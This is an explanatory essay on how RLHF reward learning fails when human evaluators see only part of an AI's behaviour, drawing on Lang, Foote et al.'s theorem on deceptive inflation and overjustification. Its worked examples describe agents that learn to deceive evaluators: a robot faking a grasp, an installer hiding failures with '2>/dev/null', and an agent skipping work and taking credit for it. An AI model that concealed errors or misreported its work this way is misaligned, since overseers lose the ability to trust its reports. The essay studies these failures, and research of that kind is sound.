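# Reward ambiguity in RLHF when human evaluators see only part of what an AI does

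## What pairwise comparisons reveal when the evaluator sees everything

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal inferred from people's choices. Evaluators compare pairs of the system's behaviours and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each behaviour a score, and the system then trains to score highly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all trained with some version of this method. If the evaluators see everything the AI does and choose in the way the standard model of human choice assumes, their choices provably determine which behaviour is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) shows that this guarantee fails when evaluators see only part of what happened. Even when they see everything, real preference data often violate the assumptions behind the guarantee.

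### From clips to a reward function

Much later work builds on the version of RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), in which agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked which was better, that they were tied, or that they could not be compared. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices. Meanwhile, the agent trained to maximise the predicted reward, and the contractors compared new clips of its behaviour. The contractors had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions. About an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which a reward function is hard to write by hand.

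A few terms carry the argument. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and a *policy* is the rule by which the AI chooses its actions. *Reward*, R, is the value of a single state. *Return*, G, adds up the rewards along a whole sequence of states, usually counting later ones for less:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If a robot earns 1 for each moment the table is clean, and the table is dirty, dirty, then clean, the return with γ = 0.9 is 0.81. Chance can affect what happens, so one policy can produce many sequences. J is the average of their returns, and the best policy is the one with the highest J.

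### The Bradley–Terry model

To infer returns from choices, RLHF needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who applied it to chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Paired comparisons were then used mainly in food technology, marketing research and sport, according to Bradley's *Paired Comparisons*.

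Each item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Taking logarithms turns ratios of strengths into differences, which gives the form that RLHF uses:

P(A over B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here A and B are sequences of states, σ is the logistic function, and β is a positive number that sets how sharply the evaluator's choices respond to a difference in return. With β = 1, the evaluator chooses each sequence 50% of the time if their returns are equal, and chooses the one with the higher return 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1, 88% if they differ by 2, and 95% if they differ by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one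 beats the other.

### Why the choices fix the return

Suppose evaluators compare every possible pair of complete sequences often enough to reveal the true choice rates, and suppose β is known. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that these rates then determine G up to an additive constant.

The logistic function always rises, so it has an inverse, the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)). If evaluators choose A over B at rate p, it follows that

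G(A) − G(B) = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p)).

Each choice rate therefore gives the difference in return between the two sequences compared. If we use any one sequence Z as a reference, the return of every other sequence is G(Z) plus a difference known from the data, so only G(Z) remains unknown. The comparisons cannot determine G(Z), because adding a constant c to every return leaves all the differences, and hence all the choice rates, unchanged.

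The missing constant c shifts the J of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change how the policies rank. There is no return ambiguity beyond this constant. But this result requires the evaluator to choose based on the full sequences, which an evaluator with a partial view can't do.

For example, let β = 1, and suppose evaluators choose A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The log-odds are about 2 and 1, so A scores about 3 higher than C. We can then predict, without running the comparison, that evaluators should choose A over C about 95% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues call the underlying rule the transitivity of odds. Here, odds of 7.3 to 1 and 2.7 to 1 multiply to about 20 to 1.

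Suppose evaluators run the comparison and A wins only 80% of the time. Those odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a gap of 1.4, but the other two rates imply a gap of 3. No assignment of returns fits all three rates, and changing β does not help, because it scales every gap by the same factor. The model is quite restrictive, since 99 gaps must determine the win rates for all 4,950 pairs of a hundred sequences.

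The proof works only if evaluators sometimes make mistakes. If they always picked the better sequence, the rate at which they preferred one sequence to another would always be 0 or 1, and their choices would reveal only the order A, B, C. That order doesn't determine whether a policy that always produces B is better than one that produces A or C with equal probability. This is why Skalse and colleagues find that error-free comparisons are less informative than noisy ones and, in general, not enough to identify the best policy when outcomes depend on chance.

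Real datasets seldom repeat a comparison often enough to measure how often evaluators prefer each answer, so they are closer to the error-free case than one might like. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that a single choice shows the direction of a preference but not its strength, so standard RLHF has to infer the sizes of the gaps from how the model generalises between comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, are less concerned, because a reward model needs only the right order to pick the best of several answers. Order is enough for that task, but choosing between gambles and training with a penalty also depend on the sizes of the gaps.

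### What the choices leave open

Even perfect knowledge of G does not determine R. In a two-state chain where a always leads to b and the sequence then ends, the return is R(a) + γR(b). Adding 1 to the reward at a and subtracting 1/γ from the reward at b changes the return by 1 − γ(1/γ) = 0, so no comparison of complete sequences can distinguish the two reward functions.

This is an instance of *potential shaping*, which assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. In the chain, Φ is 0 at a and 1/γ at b. Along a sequence, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state. If all starting states have the same potential, every return shifts by the same constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of complete sequences determine R up to such shaping, apart from rewards on steps the AI can never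 reach.

This ambiguity does not affect which policy is best in the same environment, but it can if the environment changes. If the AI becomes able to stop at *a*, which it could not do before, the altered reward overvalues stopping there by 1. Rewards for places the AI could not previously reach, which the data never constrained, may also start to affect which policy is best.

If two short clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both sums equally and leaves the evaluator's choices unchanged. Christiano and colleagues normalised their learned rewards partly for this reason. The constant is harmless when all episodes have the same length. But in a maze where the reward is −1 per step until the exit, adding 2 makes each step worth +1, so the best policy under the learned reward never leaves. Comparing clips of different lengths would identify the constant.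 In the extreme case, an evaluator compares a single step with an empty clip, whose return is 0, and the log-odds give the reward for that step directly. However, asking a contractor whether one second of behaviour is better than nothing seems impractical.

If β is unknown, comparisons also leave the scale of the returns unknown. The choice rates depend on β times G, so returns twice as large with evaluators half as sharp would produce the same rates. Multiplying all returns by a positive number does not change which policy has the highest expected return. But developers of language models usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and the scale then affects how far the trained model drifts. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(G/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales. If two answers start out equally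 likely, their returns differ by 1, and λ = 1, the better one ends up with 73% of the probability. Doubling the scale raises that to 88%, even though the evaluators' preferences are the same. Skalse and colleagues prove a related result, that the scale of the reward also affects behaviour when policies earn a bonus for staying random.

Preference data for language models has one more gap. Annotators nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt changes no predictions, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. These constants don't affect the language model's training, with or without the penalty, because the model only ever chooses among answers to the same prompt. They do matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance by keeping every answer that scores above 5. The annotators' choices don't make those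 scores comparable, so any comparability comes from how the network generalises. Sun and colleagues argue for comparing answers across prompts as well, and see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt.

### Data that do not connect

The free constants show that what we can learn about reward depends on which items are compared. With exact rates, a chain of comparisons linking all items is enough to determine the reward differences between them, as A–B and B–C were above. If the items fall into two groups with no comparison between them, each group has its own free constant, so reward differences between the groups remain unknown.

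With finite data, a connected set of comparisons does not guarantee that a best estimate of the scores exists, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses. If A has won every comparison it took part in, raising A's score always improves the fit, so no finite score is best. In 1957, Lester Ford found the exact condition for an estimate to exist. If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, as in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), it must be possible to get from every item to every other by following the arrows.

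Public leaderboards of chatbots easily meet this requirement. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons. Reward modelling falls far short of it because annotators typically see each answer only once, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. That is too few to determine the scores if each answer is scored separately. The method can still work because a neural network computes scores from features the answers share, so a judgement on one answer affects the scores of thousands of others. The theorem about unlimited data doesn't cover how well this works.

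Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) measure reward ambiguity with a connectivity score in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* The score is low when two reward functions could nearly agree on every pair in the training data and still disagree about the answers in the test. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions.

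| Training data | Connectivity to test (×10⁻⁴) | Score margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that lean towards safety questions connect poorly to the test and do worst, despite sizable margins. But the comparison covers only four datasets, the worst-connected one does slightly better than the second-worst-connected one, and the best-performing dataset had the advantage of containing the same kind of data as the test.

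### People who judge by something else

So far the evaluators have judged clips by summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt that people judge clips this way. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The second shows a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum because it ends before any penalty, but most people would surely prefer the second.

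Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, the value lost through poor decisions. When the outcomes of actions are certain, regret is the best return available at the start of the clip, minus the sum of the reward received during the clip and the best return still available at its end. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape −1. The first driver started safe, with a best available return of 0, and now faces −100, so the regret is 100. The second driver could do no better than −1 and got −1, so the regret is 0. Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted human choices in a grid-world driving task better than summed reward did, and that rewards learned by assuming regret led to better policies.

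This weakens the theorem a lot for short clips but much less for complete sequences, because the two models coincide when both sequences start in the same state, run to the end, and contain only actions with deterministic outcomes. Two finished answers to the same prompt meet these conditions fairly well.

The proof works with any strictly increasing curve in place of the logistic, provided the analyst knows which curve it is. Christiano and colleagues modified the logistic curve by assuming that contractors answer at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Given the 88% and 73% in the earlier example, a bell-curve model of the noise predicts 96% for A over C, only slightly more than the logistic model's 95%.

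Cyclic preferences are worse, because no curve can fit them. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge who compares robots on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever wins on at least two. If robot A ranks first, second and third on these features, B ranks second, third and first, and C ranks third, first and second, then the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The same cycle can arise when three people vote by majority, even if each person's preferences are consistent. This is Condorcet's paradox, and it can affect preference datasets because they pool comparisons from many people.

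Pooling also makes choice rates harder to interpret. In Sun and colleagues' account, each annotator always picks the answer they rate higher, and all the randomness comes from differences between annotators. An 88% choice rate then measures how widely annotators agree. Inferring how much better the answer is also requires an assumption about how much their tastes vary, which the choices alone do not test.

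### What training recovers when the model is false

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no Bradley–Terry score fits the true choice rates, training still returns the score whose predicted rates have the smallest average mismatch with them. The mismatch for each pair is the KL divergence, a standard measure, and the average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data.

Because of this weighting, the fitted reward depends on how often each pair is sampled, even when the evaluators' preferences stay the same. The earlier rates were 88% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 80% for A over C. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best fit predicts 80%, 65% and 88%, so every rate is off by 8 points. If A is compared with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs appears, the predictions become 75%, 60% and 81%, and the reward gap between B and C shrinks from 0.62 to 0.39.

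More data does not fix this. In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues trained on up to 131,072 comparisons whose true rates did not follow the model. The scores approached the predicted best fit, but the choice rates were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for data that did follow the model.

They also give a sufficient condition for the Bradley–Terry model to hold, which is that the winning and losing answers for each prompt come from two independent draws. Data in which someone made the good answer by editing the bad one may well violate it. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the scores measure quality. If a developer takes all the winners from one model and all the losers from another, Bradley–Terry fits the data perfectly, but an answer's score is the logarithm of the first model's probability of producing it divided by the second's, regardless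 of what anyone thinks of the answer.

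## What standard RLHF learns when the evaluator sees only part

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that evaluators were training to grasp a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. The evaluators saw the scene from one angle and could not judge depth, so they approved the behavior. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines as depth cues.

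These evaluators knew what they wanted, but the camera image didn't show the part of the state that mattered. Lang and colleagues model such cases by changing one assumption of the standard theory. The AI still sees the whole state, but the evaluator sees only an *observation* of each state, such as a camera image or a log file, and has to guess the actual state from it.

### From observations to a learned return

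After watching a sequence of observations o, the evaluator gives a probability B(s | o) to each state sequence s that could lie behind it. Together these probabilities form the *belief matrix* B. The evaluator values what they saw at its expected return,

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s), summed over all state sequences s,

and chooses between observation sequences by the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected returns in place of the true ones. Suppose a real grasp has return 1 and a fake one 0, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a hand covering the ball is holding it. Both grasps are then worth 0.9 to the evaluator.

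Standard RLHF is naive about this, because it treats the choices as judgements of the state sequences themselves. If observations are deterministic, each state sequence s always produces the same observations O(s), and has an *observed return*

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

The log-odds of the evaluator's choices give differences in G_obs, rather than in G as in the fully observed case. Unlimited comparisons therefore determine G_obs up to a constant, and naive RLHF incorrectly treats it as G. The choice rates fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so they can't be used to detect the error.

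RLHF then trains the AI to maximise J_obs, the average of G_obs over the sequences a policy produces. J_obs measures how good the behaviour looks to the evaluator, and it can rank policies differently from J. If faking a grasp always works and honest attempts visibly fail 30% of the time, faking scores 0.9 on J_obs and honest attempts score 0.63, although their true values are 0 and 0.7. Lang and colleagues note that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

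The derivation fails if observations are random, because the evaluator's choice rate is then an average over several logistic curves and its log-odds no longer equal a difference in average value. The derivation also requires that the learner be able to assign any return to each sequence, because G_obs is not always a sum of rewards for individual states.

### Two errors and two failures

For any state sequence, the evaluator's estimate can be too high or too low:

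- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are averages over the sequences it produces. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy, which in their theorem is the policy with the highest true return. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its underestimation error and its true return J are both lower.

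Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated both with examples from his childhood in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with Daniel Filan. A child told to clean the house can sweep the dirt under the couch, which makes the house look cleaner than it is. The child can also carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that the parents see the child working. This corrects the parents' opinion of the child's efforts if it was too low, but it slows the cleaning and gets in the way of the television.

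The definitions use a reference policy because almost any AI leaves people ignorant of something. Emmons gives the example of an AI that does nothing when it could have read you the phone book. You know less about the phone book than you might have, but few people would call that deception. The definitions avoid this result by counting only errors about return, and by comparing the AI with a policy that does the job well. But Filan pointed out that if the best policy keeps the evaluator unusually well informed, a policy that merely informs them less can still count as deceptive. Emmons said the team had considered letting readers choose their own reference policy, but decided that this changed the meaning of the definition too easily.

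### Why at least one failure must occur

The main theorem follows from a short piece of bookkeeping. For a given sequence at most one of the two errors is above zero, so G_obs(s) − G(s) = E⁺(s) − E⁻(s). Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

J_obs − J = overestimation error − underestimation error.

If neither the truly best policy nor the one that naive RLHF selects is optimal by the other's measure, the selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one. The left-hand side is therefore larger for the selected policy. The right-hand side must be larger too, so the selected policy has a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both. If its overestimation error is higher, it meets the definition of deceptive inflation, because its J_obs is also higher. If its underestimation error is lower, it meets the definition of overjustification, because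 its J is also lower.

The assumption that neither policy is optimal by the other's measure rules out ties. If the two policies looked equally good, a rise in overestimation error alone would meet neither definition, even though the selected policy was worse. The theorem also assumes deterministic observations and unlimited data, the conditions under which RLHF learns G_obs. It doesn't establish how much return the selected policy loses, or how often the best-looking policy differs from the best one.

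Very little of the proof is specific to RLHF. Emmons expects the same trade-off wherever a process maximises how good people believe the world to be. Filan added that people could produce the same trade-off themselves by picking whatever looks best to them.

Neither error by itself means that a policy is bad. In a simplified version of one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the evaluator cannot tell a result worth 10 from one worth 8, and values both at 9. A safe action always yields 8. A risky action yields 10 half the time and 0 the other half, and the evaluator can recognize the 0. The safe action has the higher expected value (8 against 5) and also looks better to the evaluator (9 against 4.5), so naive RLHF selects it. This choice is optimal even though the evaluator overestimates its value by 1.

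A policy can also be the wrong choice even though it is better than it looks. Suppose an evaluator can't distinguish an option worth 10 from a disaster worth −100. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, the option will look like it is worth −45, and naive RLHF will instead choose an option worth 5 that looks like it is worth 4.5. This counts as overjustification because the underestimation error falls from 55 to 0.5 while the true return falls from 10 to 5. Despite the name, the definition doesn't require the policy to justify anything to the evaluator, and the option selected here is just harder to mistake for a disaster.

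### An agent that can hide its errors

Lang and colleagues' main example is an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. It first installs drivers for a graphics card, which always succeeds and earns a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. A successful install brings the total return to 11, and a failed one brings it to −4. The agent can also discard error messages by adding "2>/dev/null" to the install command. A hidden failure has a return of −4 − r, where r is how much the evaluator dislikes the concealment.

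A successful install appears in the log either way. A hidden failure, however, leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Let h be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see such a log. They value it at

h(−4 − r) + (1 − h)(1) = 1 − h(5 + r).

The table gives the true and apparent values of the agent's three options for two settings, both with r = 1.

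| Option after installing the drivers | True value (success chance 0.5, suspicion 0.5) | Apparent value | True value (success chance 0.1, suspicion 0.9) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install, logging errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install, hiding errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With a success chance of 0.5, the best policy is to install CUDA and log any errors. But the evaluator scores a hidden failure at −2 and a logged one at −4. Hiding errors therefore appears to have an expected value of (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, and naive RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the value of hiding errors by 1.5 but would have valued honest logging correctly.

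Hiding and logging differ only when the install fails, so the success chance plays no part in the choice between them. Hiding looks better if 1 − h(5 + r) > −4, that is, if

h < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the evaluator must be at least 83% sure that such a log conceals a failure before honesty earns more reward than concealment. The threshold falls to 50% with r = 5 and to 10% with r = 45, so an evaluator who strongly dislikes concealment can be less suspicious and still reward honesty more.

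More suspicion doesn't always help. When the success chance is only 0.1, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop, but an evaluator with suspicion 0.9 who sees the resulting log estimates the return at −4.4. Attempting the install openly looks better, at −2.5, because the visible error message proves that the agent hid nothing. Naive RLHF therefore selects the attempt even though it will probably fail, which is overjustification. This choice removes an underestimation error of 5.4 but lowers the true return by 3.5.

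For any success chance p between 0 and 1/3, stopping is actually the best choice, but naive RLHF never selects it, however suspicious the evaluator is. Hiding errors produces the same log as stopping when the install fails and a visible success when it works, so the evaluator always values it more than stopping, by p(10 + h(5 + r)). When p = 0.1, even an evaluator with no suspicion, who correctly values stopping at 1, values hiding at 2. Naive RLHF picks the hidden install when suspicion is below the threshold and the open install when it is above.

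Emmons accepted Filan's description of overjustification as a tax on caution, and was not sure it is worth worrying about in itself. People want both to be informed and to have the job done, and these goals can conflict. He also saw something hopeful in it, because training that rewards hiding failures also rewards showing real successes.

### A log that is silent about success

In the paper's other example, an agent has installed Python and can then install the numerical library NumPy. By default, the log records only failures. A verbose setting also records success, but the message is so long that the evaluator would rather not see it. Compared with stopping, a successful install adds 5 to the reward, a failure subtracts 1, and a verbose success message subtracts a further r. With a success chance of 0.5 and r = 1, the default install has an expected reward 2 higher than stopping, and the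 verbose install 1.5 higher.

Naive RLHF never selects the default install. If the install works, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped, and if it fails, the log shows the failure, so stopping always looks better to the evaluator. The agent's choice instead depends on how strongly the evaluator believes that silence means success, and it switches at 30%. At 90%, stopping looks like a gain of 4.5, so the agent skips the install and takes credit for it. This meets both definitions, because it also removes the small underestimation error of the default install. At 10%, stopping looks like a gain of only 0.5, so the agent uses the verbose setting to prove that the install succeeded.

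Lang and colleagues checked the thresholds in both examples by simulation. They fixed the success chance at 0.5 and varied the penalties and the evaluator's beliefs. For each setting, they fitted a reward for every state to the exact choice rates of a simulated evaluator, then computed the best policy for those rewards. In the CUDA example, the behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold. In the NumPy example, the behaviour matched the prediction in all but four settings, where the agent used verbose logging instead of skipping the install. This is probably because G_obs in this example is not a sum of rewards for individual states, so the fit can only approximate it and undervalues stopping as a result. Because the evaluator was also simulated, the match confirms the algebra but doesn't show how real people read logs.

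### Would better evaluators avoid the problem?

Real people don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, as the evidence on regret and cyclic preferences suggested. Lang and colleagues call it an optimistic assumption, since it lets naive RLHF extract exact values from noisy choices, and they expect practical problems to be at least as bad. They also show that in some environments no other way of choosing would help. Suppose three actions aim for results worth 0, 1 and 10, and the evaluator can't tell the 1 from the 10. The action that aims for 10 is best, but 5% of the time it yields the 0 instead. However the evaluator chooses, the 1 and the 10 must receive the same learned value. If that value is higher than the one learned for the 0, the action that aims for 1 looks best, because it never yields the 0. If it is lower, the action that yields 0 looks best. Naive RLHF therefore never has a reason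 to favour the action that aims for 10.

An evaluator's beliefs help only if they are accurate about the behaviour that results from training. In the CUDA example, suppose that half of the drivers-only logs in the training data conceal a failure. A suspicion of 0.5 is then accurate for those data, but with r = 1 the agent learns to hide every failure. Once it does, every drivers-only log it produces conceals one, so a suspicion of 0.5 is too low.

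Lang and colleagues prove that the problem disappears, with J_obs equal to J, if the evaluator knows the exact policy behind each sequence, knows how the environment works, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. An evaluator who knew that the agent always hides failures would value a drivers-only log at −5 and would estimate the value of hiding at 3.0, its true value. If they knew instead that the agent always stops, they would value the same log at 1. Under these conditions, overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average, even if the evaluator observes nothing. But Lang and colleagues describe the conditions as unrealistic.

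Without that knowledge, the evaluator's beliefs about the AI's policy help determine that policy. As Filan put it, an evaluator who thinks deception very unlikely may get a deceptive AI, and one who thinks it likely may get an AI that overjustifies. The evaluator is right only if their belief produces an AI that matches it. Emmons said the team had also considered evaluators who strategically choose how to interpret what they see to get better behaviour. In the CUDA example with r = 1, an evaluator could do this at a success chance of 0.5 by treating every drivers-only log as a cover-up, but no such strategy works when the chance is below 1/3.

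### Deception without intent

Lang and colleagues base the term "deceptive inflation" on Peter Park and colleagues' definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The higher overestimation error represents the false beliefs, and the higher J_obs represents what the AI pursues instead of the truth. Neither condition requires intent. Emmons said that this was deliberate, and that the definition covers an AI that learns by trial and error which behaviour earns approval, without any model of the evaluator's mind.

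Many researchers would also require intent for behaviour to count as deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) identifies this requirement as the central dispute over how to define the term. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief that the model itself considers false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intent out because it is still unclear whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. Its functional definition comes from research on animal behaviour, which faces the same difficulty.

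Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows a problem with defining deception purely by behaviour. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, which looks like deceit, but the program doesn't select the denial because it misleads anyone. Shkolnikov accepts that Park and colleagues' definition is useful for classifying risks, but finds it too coarse to explain why a system behaved as it did.

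The CUDA agent differs from the coin-flipping program because its behaviour depends on whether misleading the evaluator brings a higher reward. If suspicion rises above the threshold, naive RLHF selects honest logging. This dependence arises in training and need not exist within the trained agent. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains a test of intent by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if, were that outcome guaranteed anyway, some alternative policy would be just as good to it. Naive RLHF gives a hidden failure a higher learned reward than a logged one. An agent that simply maximises this reward would keep hiding failures even if the evaluator's good opinion were guaranteed, so it does not intend to mislead. An agent that wanted the good opinion itself would meet the test for intent. The two agents would behave identically in training,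 and the theorem applies to both.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must privately keep an accurate picture of the truth. Lang and colleagues assume that the AI sees the whole state, which makes such a picture possible but doesn't establish that the AI has one. Whether it has one affects which remedies could work. A log that always records failures would remove the incentive to hide them in either case. But a method that looks for a concealed truth inside the model can succeed only if the model represents that truth.

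## What remains unknown when the evaluator's beliefs are modelled

Naive RLHF fails because it treats judgements of a log as judgements of what happened. A designer who knew the belief matrix B could avoid this mistake by looking for a return function G whose expected values, B·G, explain the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues show that this method can recover the true return function in some environments, but that in others no amount of feedback is enough, even if the designer knows B perfectly.

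### Changes that leave every choice the same

A return function is *feedback-compatible* if an evaluator who held it would make exactly the same choices as the real one. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ is feedback-compatible if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ,

where c is a constant. The matrix Γ turns a reward for each state into a return for each sequence by adding up the rewards. Its image, im Γ, contains every return function that some state-by-state reward could produce. The kernel of B, written ker B, contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs. The *return ambiguity* consists of the changes that belong to both sets. If only the zero change does, the choices determine G up to a constant.

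The proof starts from the log-odds, as in the fully observed case. If two return functions produce the same choice rates, they produce the same differences between expected returns, so B·G̃ and B·G differ by a constant c. The probabilities in each row of B sum to 1, so adding c to every return adds c to every expected return. Therefore B·(G̃ − G − c) = 0, so G̃ − G − c is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃ and G both come from state rewards, and so does a constant return when all sequences have the same length. Conversely, adding an element of ker B to a return function doesn't change the expected returns, so the choice rates stay the same.

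When the evaluator sees everything, B is the identity matrix and its kernel contains only zero, which gives the earlier result. But if observations are deterministic and two sequences look the same, B has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel also contains nonzero changes. Whether ambiguity remains then depends on whether any of these nonzero changes is in im Γ, meaning that assigning a reward to each state could produce it.

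Adding an element of the return ambiguity raises the returns of some sequences and lowers those of others, so it can change which policy is best. Potential shaping does not change the best policy, because it shifts all returns by the same constant.

### Two gaps in the CUDA example

In the CUDA example, a successful install has a return of 11 and leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. Suppose an evaluator who sees a success thinks the two cases are equally likely. If we add 10 to the return of a success with suppression and subtract 10 from the return of a success without it, the evaluator still expects a return of (21 + 1)/2 = 11. Neither sequence can produce any other log, so all the evaluator's choices stay the same. However, the change in returns changes the best policy, as the table shows for a success chance of 0.5 and r = 1.

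| Option after installing the drivers | True value | Value under the altered returns |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 1 |
| Install, logging errors | 3.5 | (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5 |
| Install, hiding errors | 3.0 | (21 − 5)/2 = 8 |

A learner that has B exactly right can still settle on the altered returns and train the agent to hide errors. The resulting loss is the chance that the install fails times r, the evaluator's penalty for concealment. The loss is only 0.5 here, but it would be 22.5 with r = 45. Changing the returns by 10 would then no longer make hiding look best, but changing them by 50 would, and the feedback is also consistent with that change. Naive RLHF selects honest logging at r = 45 as long as suspicion exceeds 10%, so the belief-aware learner could do much worse than naive RLHF.

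The feedback in this example also doesn't determine whether hiding a failure is better or worse than stopping. With a suspicion of 0.5, the evaluator values the drivers-only log at −2, halfway between the returns for stopping (1) and a hidden failure (−5), and would still value it at −2 if the two returns were swapped. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator is equally suspicious of a completely empty log, which the agent leaves if it does nothing or if it hides a failed install without drivers. The same swap works there, and some set of state rewards produces both swaps without affecting any other log. A learner that swapped these returns would value hiding errors at (11 + 1)/2 = 6.

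### How feedback can separate states that look alike

When the AI makes a single choice, feedback can never show which of two states is better if they look the same to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions, two of which look alike. Some reward compatible with the feedback ranks one of the look-alikes first, even if that action is truly the worst of the three. This need not hold in longer sequences, because the same state can occur in several situations and the evaluator's beliefs may differ between them.

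Suppose the evaluator in the CUDA example has a suspicion of 0.5 for the drivers-only log but 0.2 for the empty one. With r = 1, they value these logs at −2 and −1.2. Comparing logged failures with and without the drivers shows that the drivers alone are worth 1. If suspicion were equal, the drivers-only log would therefore score 1 higher than the empty log, but it scores 0.8 lower. The extra 0.3 of suspicion accounts for this difference of 1.8, so a hidden failure must be 1.8/0.3 = 6 worse than stopping, which is the correct value. The difference in value between the two kinds of success is still unknown, because success appears in only one log.

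In another of the paper's examples, the length of a stay also helps distinguish the values of two hidden states that look alike. The AI tends to leave one state, the quick one, sooner than the other, the slow one. Suppose the evaluator thinks the AI was in the quick state with 80% probability after a one-step stay and 50% after a two-step stay. If they value the short stay at 2 and the long stay at 7, without discounting, then the quick state must be worth 1 per step and the slow one 6. If the AI left both states at the same rate, both judgements would weight the states 50–50, and they would not determine each state's value.

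The NumPy example has no ambiguity, even though a silent success and stopping after Python leave the same log. Logs with only one possible explanation determine what stopping is worth. An agent that visibly fails to install NumPy without Python gets 1 less than an agent that does nothing, so a failure lowers the reward by 1. Stopping after Python must then be worth 1 more than a visible failure after Python. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means success values the silent log at 4.5 more than stopping, so a silent success is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5 more than stopping. If the evaluator is only 10% sure, the log is worth 0.5 more, and 0.5/0.1 again gives 5.

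This inference assumes that a failed install is equally bad with or without Python, since each state has one fixed reward. If a failure annoyed people more once Python was in place, the learner would infer the wrong value for a silent success. The learner could not detect this error, because some set of state rewards would still fit every choice.

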